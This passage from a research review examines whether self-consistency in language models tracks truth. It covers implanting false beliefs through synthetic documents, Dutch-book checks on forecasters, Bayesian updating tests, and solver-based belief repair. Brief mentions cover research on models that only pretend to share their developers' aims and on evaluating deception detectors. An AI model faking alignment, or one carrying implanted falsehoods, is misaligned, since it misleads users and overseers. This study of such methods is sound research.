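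Variety in the documents also mattered, but only on some tests. When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the original description, the model answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the claim in distantly related tasks. A model that has read about hot ovens in recipes, safety manuals and equipment catalogues has seen the claim alongside many of its consequences.

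In terms of Lewis's example, the documents amount to 40,000 copies of one witness's report, so their agreement is no evidence that the description is true. Training doesn't correct for this, because each document counts towards the training objective as if it were a separate report. The more closely the documents agree, the more strongly they push the model towards the same claim.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) studied the same problem in models with no earlier knowledge. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability that a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions his program could have generated. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would give the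 correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters had a 59.0% preference for the correct solutions, where 50% means no preference. When the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. So the model favoured correct solutions over random errors but had no preference when the errors were consistent. Larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Their preference for correct solutions was about five percentage points above 50% when the errors had no learnable pattern and about seven points below 50% when they did.

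Three smaller models were exceptions, showing no preference for truth even over random errors. Another exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a calculation, which left the correct solutions with 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov withdrew his original explanation, that random errors lose because they are harder to compress, after two experiments failed to support it. But the main comparison fits the isolation objection to coherentism, because the models had equal amounts of truth and consistent falsehood and no other evidence to distinguish them.

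### Why some false claims stayed brittle

Llama 3.3 had much other evidence besides the invented documents, which limited their effect. After training on documents that stated a false inverse-cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems and even to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false, so it had no settled belief about the law.

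The inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with many of the model's other beliefs. Doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter, and planets would have no stable orbits. Adding the law to the model's beliefs without contradiction would require discarding much of its astronomy or adding many ad hoc explanations. Adding the false Kansas result would require far fewer changes.

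Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by having the untrained model choose between the true and false versions of each claim and recording the probability it gave to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation on most measures of later belief. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted much less.

More documents could partly make up for low plausibility. After 10,000 documents, the model believed most of the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, while its belief in the egregious ones kept increasing up to 40,000. Repeating documents worked less well than adding new ones. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly write an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip the code that follows. The model's answers supported it about 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different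 documents, but only 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

This suggests that a large body of true beliefs protects a model against a falsehood that doesn't fit, but the experiment doesn't establish why. The cake claim is in the egregious grade even though it contradicts no law of physics and has few consequences outside baking, but it does contradict a very large number of recipes. The inverse-cube law conflicts both with many direct statements of the correct law and with everything that follows from it. Separating the effect of repetition from that of coherence would require pairs of claims that the training data contradict equally often, where one claim has many more consequences than the other. If models resisted both claims equally, the resistance would come from repetition in the training data rather than from coherence.

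### What longer reasoning did

A model that thinks for longer has more chance to notice that a belief conflicts with the rest of what it knows. The researchers tested this with six of the claims on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. They varied the amount of reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or for between five seconds and a working day of thought. They also forced it to use a fixed number of tokens.

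None of these methods consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. In one answer about cakes, Qwen mentioned that 350°F was common advice, compared it with 450°F, and chose 450°F. It switched between the true and false answers partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved from false to true on egregious claims and from true to false on more plausible ones. This is what we would expect if reasoning makes an answer consistent with the model's other beliefs, including those that came from the invented documents.

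The test stopped at 1,200 tokens, or about two pages, because Qwen mostly repeated itself beyond that. Current models can reason usefully for far longer. Slocum and colleagues also point out that developers had not trained these models to question their firmly held beliefs, so a model with such training might do better. In three families of open models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The method also worked very well on GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested.

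*Propensities Please* (2026) uses the method to expose models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It describes training on about 1,000 documents written by GPT-5.6 Luna. These contain two million tokens, a tenth of what Slocum and colleagues used, and after about one million the models already recalled the claims well. Recalling a claim is easier than defending it or using it in tasks only distantly related to it, so this doesn't show that the smaller set produces equally deep beliefs.

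Information from a simulated web search did weaken the beliefs. When the search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the false claim fell substantially. Merely pointing out facts that conflicted with the claim achieved little, because the model would respond that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and accept both the facts and the claim. But when a model that had not been trained on the invented documents received a detailed account of the false world from the search, it accepted that account about as often as the trained models accepted the truth. A search result can therefore correct a false belief, but only because these models follow search results whether they are true or not.

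### Belief or role-play?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a general doubt about these results. Checking whether training has implanted a belief requires the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model has one. Even when we know how a claim got into the model, the model may be playing a role, or may treat the claim as true in one setting and false in another.

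Slocum and colleagues tested one kind of role-play by telling a Llama model that had not been trained on the invented documents to pretend that a false claim was true. It scored highly on direct questions but did poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also often dropped the claim in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. In these situations, the trained models stuck to the subtle claims, and to those about events before the cutoff, much more often. So they were not simply doing what a model does when told to pretend, although the training itself may have taught them to play a role.

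Later work has found that implanted claims don't always spread as far as the Fibonacci claim did. The 2026 conference paper *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions. Training on politically slanted conversations did affect practical tasks. The cake result may have been different because a program for an oven needs a temperature, while few tasks require an opinion about the gig economy.

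Documents can affect values in combination with other training, though. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about a specification for their behavior. After identical further training, the models could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents had described.

Even factual claims can spread unevenly to a model's related beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* used probes to estimate the credences of two small Llama models before and after training on the cake documents. In the 8-billion-parameter model, credence in the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but average credence in 20 related claims that should have become more likely fell from 0.47 to 0.45. In the 3-billion-parameter model, credence in the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80 and average credence in the related claims rose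 from 0.48 to 0.75, but some unrelated beliefs changed too. The same difficulty arises when models are updated with true facts, and some researchers have trained models directly on the consequences of what they learn.

The training also narrowed the gap between the model's credence in true and false statements on unrelated subjects. Before training, the probe measured the larger model's average credence as 0.90 in plainly true statements and 0.02 in plainly false ones. After training on documents claiming that the results of arithmetic vary from place to place, the averages were 0.70 and 0.03. Training on neutral or truthful conversations had no such effect, but training on ordinary mathematics lowered the average for true statements to 0.80. Part of the change may therefore come from the unfamiliar subject matter rather than the falsehood.

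The same measurements allow a rough check of self-consistency. The experiment tested both the 20 related claims and their negations, so a consistent model's average credences for the two sets should add up to 1. For the smaller model, they added up to 0.88 before the cake training and 1.09 after it. For the larger model, the sum fell from 0.87 to 0.80. A probe's output is only an estimate of a credence, but by these figures neither model was consistent about baking even before the training.

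## Forecasts and bets: do coherent probabilities mean accurate ones?

Slocum and colleagues knew which of their models' beliefs were false because they had chosen the falsehoods themselves. With a forecast, nobody knows the answer yet. If a model gives a government a 60% chance of falling by March and a 55% chance of surviving, we have to wait until March to judge its accuracy. But the two probabilities add up to 115%, so we already know they are inconsistent.

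This makes forecasting a good place to find out whether consistency is a sign of accuracy. If the two go together, consistency could help people judge forecasts about 2040, which nobody can score for years. (Forecasting researchers usually call self-consistent probabilities "coherent".)

Consistency and accuracy could rise together across models simply because more capable models are better at most things. If so, making a particular model more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. The evidence for the correlation differs greatly in strength from the evidence for a causal effect.

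### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

One way to measure inconsistency is to treat each credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and suppose the model will buy or sell at its own prices. If the model gives a candidate a 0.5 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of not winning, a bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor pays $1 and keeps 10 cents whoever wins. Traders call a riskless profit like this arbitrage, and philosophers call the set of bets a Dutch book.

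De Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a set of credences exactly when they break the laws of probability. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that researchers can therefore test whether a set of stated probabilities is coherent without knowing any of the outcomes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a version in which the bettor replaces the model's numbers with consistent ones. For changing a credence from p<sub>0</sub> to p, the bettor earns ln(p/p<sub>0</sub>) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) if it doesn't. Changing 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 earns about 0.01 in total whoever wins. In general, if the model has a credence of p in a claim and q in its negation, the largest profit the bettor can guarantee is

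$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This measure gives 0.01 for credences of 0.5 and 0.6 but 0.057 for credences of 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. It is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in a credence matters more.

Paleka and colleagues wrote ten kinds of check and asked a model each question separately. They counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01. The table shows the results on five of the ten checks for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024. The first figure in each pair is for questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the second is for questions generated from news articles.

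| Check | What the laws of probability require | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Credences in P and not-P add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same credence | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q gets at least as much credence as P | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" gets no more credence than P or Q alone, and no less than their sum minus 1 | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
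| Conditional | Credence in P, times credence in Q given P, equals credence in "P and Q" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

The last column of the table shows how strongly the models' inconsistency correlated with their inaccuracy, where 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, some of them both with and without written reasoning, on events from mid-2024 that happened after the models' training data ended. They left out any forecaster that did worse than guessing. Over all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for questions from the news. With a second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random variation in a forecaster's answers, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

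The conditional check predicted accuracy best, perhaps because it is hard to pass without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but it fails the conditional check. If it gives 50% to A and 50% to B given A, it should give 25% to A and B together, not 50%.

General ability could explain much of the correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy. The models' error rates on college-level exam questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency.

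Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including the much newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on stock returns. They showed a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, using a separate conversation for each range. They then computed the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting at those probabilities.

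In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock falling by up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to it rising by less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to either happening. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. If tickets that pay $1 are priced at these probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

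The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216 (answering 50% every time would score 0.25). But the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Some of the models may have seen the share prices in training, which would have made their forecasts more accurate and more consistent, and so increased the correlation. But a model that remembered many of the prices would have scored far better than 0.197. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. The correlation holds because real models don't make forecasts like that.

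Good calibration doesn't guarantee consistency either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that models that appeared well calibrated still gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods of improving calibration left these violations unchanged.

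### Models that bet against their own forecasts

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are consistent when they use forecasts to make decisions and when they revise them after learning something new. It tested seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To test revision, they showed each model part of a patient's medical record and asked for a one-letter answer on whether the patient had diabetes. They took the model's credence from the probabilities it gave to the two possible letters. Then they revealed the rest of the record and asked again. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and how likely if the patient didn't, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second credence should have been.

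The models' stated credences differed from the calculated ones by up to 30% on average. Llama came closest to Bayes' rule. For every model except GPT-4o, the second credence predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, even though the model had more information.

To test whether models bet in line with their stated probabilities, Pal and colleagues asked them for probabilities on 366 open Metaculus questions, then showed them market odds and asked them to place a bet. A model with a credence of 0.6 should bet on "yes" if the market's probability is 0.45. No model bet on the side that matched its stated credence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. The arithmetic of betting can't explain these failures, because most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so perfectly.

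The models may have changed their estimates between the two requests. The betting prompt told them to form their own estimate before betting and allowed them to reason, so they could have bet in line with a new estimate. Smolin and Wilder found that such changes are common. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case was due to differences between the pieces of reasoning. Betting on a new estimate is less strange than betting against a current one, but it still shows that the model has no settled credence that carries over between conversations.

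Accurate models also had these problems. Of the seven models, those that followed Bayes' rule more closely also predicted diabetes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But betting in line with stated credences correlated less strongly with forecasting well (0.11 to 0.64, depending on the method) and with good calibration (−0.46 to 0.25). All these figures are rough because they come from only seven models. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, the best result of the seven. Yet when a user challenged its answers, it was slightly more likely to abandon the ones it was confident in than the ones it doubted.

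### One hidden credence behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder reached a more favourable conclusion with newer models. They made 16 requests about each case, three for a probability and 13 for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. In one request, they told the model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 20%. In another, they offered it a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. In a third, they told it that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm. All three call for a "yes" when the model's credence is above 0.2.

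Their statistical model assumes that a language model has one hidden credence z for each case, and that z affects every response. For the yes/no decision number j, it assumes that

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = a_j + b_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Because b<sub>j</sub> is positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely, and a larger b<sub>j</sub> makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. Together, a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> set the point at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no". If b<sub>j</sub> is 1 and a<sub>j</sub> is 1.39, that point is z = 0.2. Stated probabilities are assumed to vary randomly around z.

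Smolin and Wilder estimated a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from one kind of response and used it to predict the other. For the most capable models, these predictions correctly ordered 80 to 95% of the pairs of cases with different responses, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

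The test estimates each decision's threshold from the model's behaviour, so a model that is told to act at 20% but always waits until its credence reaches 35% can still score well. Smolin and Wilder checked separately whether models followed the stated thresholds, and found that weaker models often did not. Many also required a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

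The test also never elicits credences in both a claim and its negation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that someone can truthfully report the beliefs they act on even if those beliefs break the laws of probability. A model could therefore do well on Smolin and Wilder's test and badly on the checks by Paleka and colleagues.

The results of Pal and colleagues may differ for several other reasons. The two studies had no models in common, and most of Pal and colleagues' models were older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder prompted models to reason before answering, whereas the diabetes test allowed only a single letter. This difference probably matters a lot, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models from various families and release years do not update accurately without reasoning.

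The diabetes test also required the models to revise a credence during a conversation, while Smolin and Wilder's main test gave them all the information at once. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can start close to Bayes' rule but move away from it as an interaction goes on. Repeating the Metaculus bets with GPT-5.6 Terra would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tests.

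### Are more capable models more consistent?

On the whole, more capable models are more coherent, as Smolin and Wilder's results suggest. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models update their beliefs more closely in line with Bayes' rule. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes asking models the same questions repeatedly, using questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a changed answer. The most advanced models rarely contradicted themselves, but models with extra training on a narrow task often did.

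The most consistent of the fifteen models in Andrews and Sarkar's test, however, was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, which beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet even its forecasts became less consistent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The effect was largest when users said they felt optimistic about the stock or that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. Remarks like these could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

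Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 ranges in a single prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Similarly, *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that stronger models are mostly consistent within a dialogue but often inconsistent across conversations. It seems that a capable model can make its probabilities coherent when it considers them together, but that its separate answers don't all come from one stored set of credences.

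Training on text may be partly responsible for incoherent probabilities. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a collection of text by two authors who disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. The style of a question is evidence of which author is writing, so a perfect predictor of the text might give the claim a credence of 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other. A bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, sell an identical one for 60 cents, and make 20 cents whether or not the claim was true. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the predictor is already perfect.

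A model can appear consistent because it is overconfident, and measuring inconsistency alone would not reveal this. If it assigns a probability of 1 to a claim and 0 to the claim's negation, the two add up to 1 even if the claim is false. When Dragonevskiy tested small models, Qwen2.5-7B appeared almost perfectly consistent within a single question format, but it was nearly certain about most of its answers, including many about invented people and objects.

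### Does making a model consistent make it accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tried the most direct method, adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent. Their ArbitrageForecaster asked GPT-4o mini a question and some logically related ones, replaced its answers with the consistent probabilities a bettor would move them to, and returned the new probability for the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check used to adjust them, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

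The reduction in squared error that de Finetti's theorem guarantees can be very small, and it applies only to the set of credences as a whole. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.5 in a candidate's victory and 0.6 in their defeat. Changing these to 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the total squared error by only 0.005. If the candidate wins, the forecast of defeat improves but the forecast of victory gets worse. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the two forecasts, which may be the one that got worse.

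Dragonevskiy also tried correcting a small model's answers without training it. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that asked about the same claim in different ways. A tendency to say "yes" could explain the improvement with negations. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation. The nearest consistent pair is 0.6 and 0.4, which removes the bias and keeps the claim more probable than its negation. Asking about the same claim in two ways doesn't help like this, because both answers can have the same bias.

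The diabetes experiment is more encouraging. For six of the seven models, the credence that Pal and colleagues calculated with Bayes' rule predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own revised credence. Here the correction replaced a poor estimate with one based on the model's better judgements. There is no reason to expect an improvement when the credences a correction relies on are no better than the one it changes.

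Training a model to be consistent can make it less accurate. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on facts with known answers and added a penalty for any profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies between its credences in a claim and its negation, or in the same claim presented in two formats. In four runs, the typical inconsistency between claims and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but half of the runs produced models that avoided the penalty without being accurate. Some of these models gave every claim a credence of 0.5, and others gave confident, consistent credences regardless of whether the claims were true.

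Dragonevskiy then also scored the claims in the bets against the truth wherever it was known. This made training more stable, although one or two of the ten runs still went wrong. Inconsistency fell to 0.0015, and the models answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for models trained on the facts without the penalty. This difference is well within the variation between runs. *From Drift to Coherence* similarly reports that its methods made models' probabilities more consistent "without sacrificing accuracy". Neither result shows that consistency made the models more accurate.

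Training for accuracy, on the other hand, can improve consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles and trained Qwen3-8B on how the events turned out. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency. The model became more accurate and better calibrated, and did much better on consistency checks for long-range forecasts. If training on outcomes generally has this effect, consistent models will tend to be accurate even if consistency itself doesn't improve their forecasts.

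## REFLEX and BeliefBank: adding a component that removes contradictions

When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve. Other researchers had already tried something similar with yes/no claims, which logic often links more tightly than it links forecasts. They left the language model unchanged and added a separate program that collected the model's answers, connected them with logical rules, and searched for the set of answers that best fitted both the rules and the model's confidence.

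Current models still contradict themselves in ways that such a program could catch. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions and their negated versions. The models changed their answers only 29 to 63% of the time. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 50% of problems with nested negations.

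### Choosing the best consistent set

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in "a whale is a fish" and 0.4 in "a whale has gills". Taken one at a time, its answers are yes, which is wrong, and no, which is right. Now add the rule that fish have gills. Each possible pair of answers gets a score, found by multiplying the credences in the two answers:

| Is a whale a fish? | Does it have gills? | Score | Allowed by the rule? |
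|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |

The model's original pair of answers scores highest but violates the rule. In the best remaining pair, which scores 0.36, the whale is a fish with gills, so the repair removes the contradiction by changing the one answer that was right.

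Now suppose the model also has a credence of 0.95 in "a whale is a mammal", and add the rule that no mammal is a fish. The set in which the whale is a mammal, has no gills and is not a fish scores 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.057. The set in which it is not a mammal, has gills and is a fish scores only 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.018. Every belief in the best set is now true.

The belief about mammals doesn't have to be stronger than the belief about fish. A credence above about 0.86 is enough, because keeping the belief that a whale is a fish also requires accepting that it has gills, which has a low credence. Two weaker beliefs would also work. If the model had credences of 0.75 in "a whale feeds its young on milk" and "a whale's ancestors lived on land", and the rules said that neither is true of fish, the right answers would score 0.034 and the fish answers 0.023. So repair helps when the true beliefs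 are more numerous, better connected or more confidently held than the false ones, but it removes true beliefs when the false ones have these advantages.

Scoring every combination soon becomes impractical, since 30 claims already have more than a billion. Researchers therefore translate the task into a weighted maximum satisfiability problem, or weighted MaxSAT, for which efficient solvers exist. Each answer and each rule carries a penalty for breaking it, and the solver looks for the set of answers with the smallest total penalty. If p is the model's credence in its original answer, the penalty that reproduces the scores above is

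$$\text{cost of changing the answer} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The penalty is 2.20 for changing "fish", 0.41 for changing "no gills", and 2.94 for changing "mammal". With only the gills rule, the repair with the lowest penalty is to change "no gills" to "gills". When the mammal rule is added, the best repair is to give up "fish", because keeping it would require changing both other beliefs, for a total penalty of 0.41 + 2.94 = 3.35.

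Rules can also have finite penalties, which is useful because many rules have exceptions. A solver can then violate a doubtful rule if satisfying it would mean changing several high-confidence answers.

### BeliefBank and its handmade rules

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to Macaw, a question-answering model that is very small by today's standards. The researchers asked Macaw whether 12,525 simple claims about 85 animals and plants were true. They asked in ten equal batches, and after each batch a solver revised all the answers so far. The solver's 2,612 rules, such as "dogs have tails" and "nothing is both a dog and a bird", came from public databases, and the researchers checked many by hand.

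Consistency, measured as how often the system accepted a rule's conclusion when it accepted the rule's condition, rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy rose too, from 69.3 to 85.8 on the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true claims that received a "yes".

Macaw's mistakes were mostly false claims that it accepted, which helps explain the accuracy gain. It accepted about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of the claims it accepted were true. One of the false ones was that a poodle is a bathroom. Because Macaw accepted nearly all the true claims, a false belief usually conflicted with many true ones, as in the second whale example. For instance, Macaw believed that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with "a pine is a tree" and many other beliefs, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

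The solver sometimes replaced a correct belief with a false one. Macaw correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but it also believed that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules counted these traits as evidence that an animal is a cat. Together they outweighed a strong rule to the contrary, so the solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

The improvement can't all be attributed to self-consistency. The handmade rules came from outside the model. The researchers also used them to make the answer key, labelling some claims by hand and inferring the labels of others from the rules, so enforcing the same rules would tend to move the model's answers towards the key.

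### Getting the rules from models

Writing rules by hand is impractical for most subjects. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that gets the rules from a second model. This model is trained to compare sentences, and it predicts whether each answer in a batch implies or contradicts another. If the first model names Tbilisi as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan, ConCoRD can detect the conflict and change the answer for Afghanistan to that model's next choice, Kabul.

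On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 score from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the second model's predictions with BeliefBank's handmade rules, consistency rose to 93.4% but the F1 score fell to 86.2. They suggest that ConCoRD's F1 score was higher because it filtered out doubtful relations instead of following a fixed list. They also used claims with known answers to set how much weight the solver gave the rules relative to Macaw's answers.

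Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model supply its own rules. Their system, REFLEX, turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a claim and asks the model for reasons that would make it true. For "giraffes give live birth", the reasons might be that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. REFLEX then asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the claim. It repeats the process for the reasons themselves, to a depth of five steps, and also adds the negation of every claim. A MaxSAT solver then finds the repair of the whole network with the smallest total penalty for overriding the model's beliefs and rules.

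In one case, the model denied that heating ice would leave a puddle, although it believed that heating ice melts it, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that the conclusion follows. The solver reversed the denial, which made the final answer correct.

The table shows the three systems' results. The models, questions and measures differ between systems, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Accuracy is the F1 score for BeliefBank and ConCoRD, and the multiple-choice score for REFLEX.

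| System | Source of the rules | Questions | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Databases checked by people | Animals and plants | 72.5 → 96.0 | 69.3 → 85.8 |
| ConCoRD | A second model | Animals and plants | 83.5 → 92.0 | 83.1 → 91.4 |
| REFLEX | The model itself | EntailmentBank (science) | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| REFLEX | The model itself | OBQA (science) | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
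| REFLEX | The model itself | QuaRTz (science) | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

REFLEX made the model much more consistent but hardly changed its accuracy. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8% on the EntailmentBank questions used to tune REFLEX's settings, but most of that gain disappeared on new questions.

The lack of an outside signal is one likely reason, but the type of question may matter too. Macaw's main fault was saying "yes" too often, and rules about incompatible claims are good at correcting that. A multiple-choice question already makes a model compare the options and pick one, so a tendency to say "yes" does less harm and leaves less for a solver to fix. Running REFLEX on BeliefBank's questions, once with handmade rules and once with its own, would separate the two explanations.

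### Wrong rules and the cost of finding them

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had not produced an important rule. For example, when asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, REFLEX chose "a lung" over "the liver" because its network lacked the rule that people can live with one lung. Another 30% or so involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct. In one case, the model was confident that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the model's correct answer about deltas to a wrong one.

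Wrong rules caused about 10% of the failures. For example, the model concluded that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour from the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement. REFLEX asks the model to check each rule, but the same model proposed the rules, so it may approve bad ones.

The solver took less than a millisecond per question. Building the network took much longer, because a typical one had about 600 claims and rules, and each request to the model took about two seconds. Kassner and colleagues estimated ten seconds per question if as many requests as possible ran in parallel, and several minutes if they ran one after another.

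### Newer repair systems

Newer systems often avoid invented rules by working on problems that come with their own rules. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) gave models short case files, such as the rules for scheduling meetings, and asked several related questions about each. The model had to say whether a claim followed from the file, contradicted it, or was unknown. It then translated each answer into logic, and a solver checked that answer against the file and the earlier answers. If there was a contradiction, the solver identified the conflicting claims and the model tried to revise as few of them as possible.

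With the solver, the share of question sets that DeepSeek-R1 answered without a contradiction rose from 56% to 94%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Step-by-step reasoning without the solver reached 84% accuracy, and a majority vote over 20 samples reached 86%, but these methods left only 60% and 63% of the sets free of contradictions. The solver method was also faster than voting, taking 1.55 times as long as a direct answer compared with 2.75 times.

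Consistency with a true case file was 94%, but accuracy was only 85%. A model can be wrong without contradicting the file, for example by saying that a claim follows when the file leaves it open. A model that always answered "unknown" would be perfectly consistent, because it would make no claims that could clash, but it would be mostly useless. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed. Translation also caused errors, failing in 8 of 100 cases they checked by hand.

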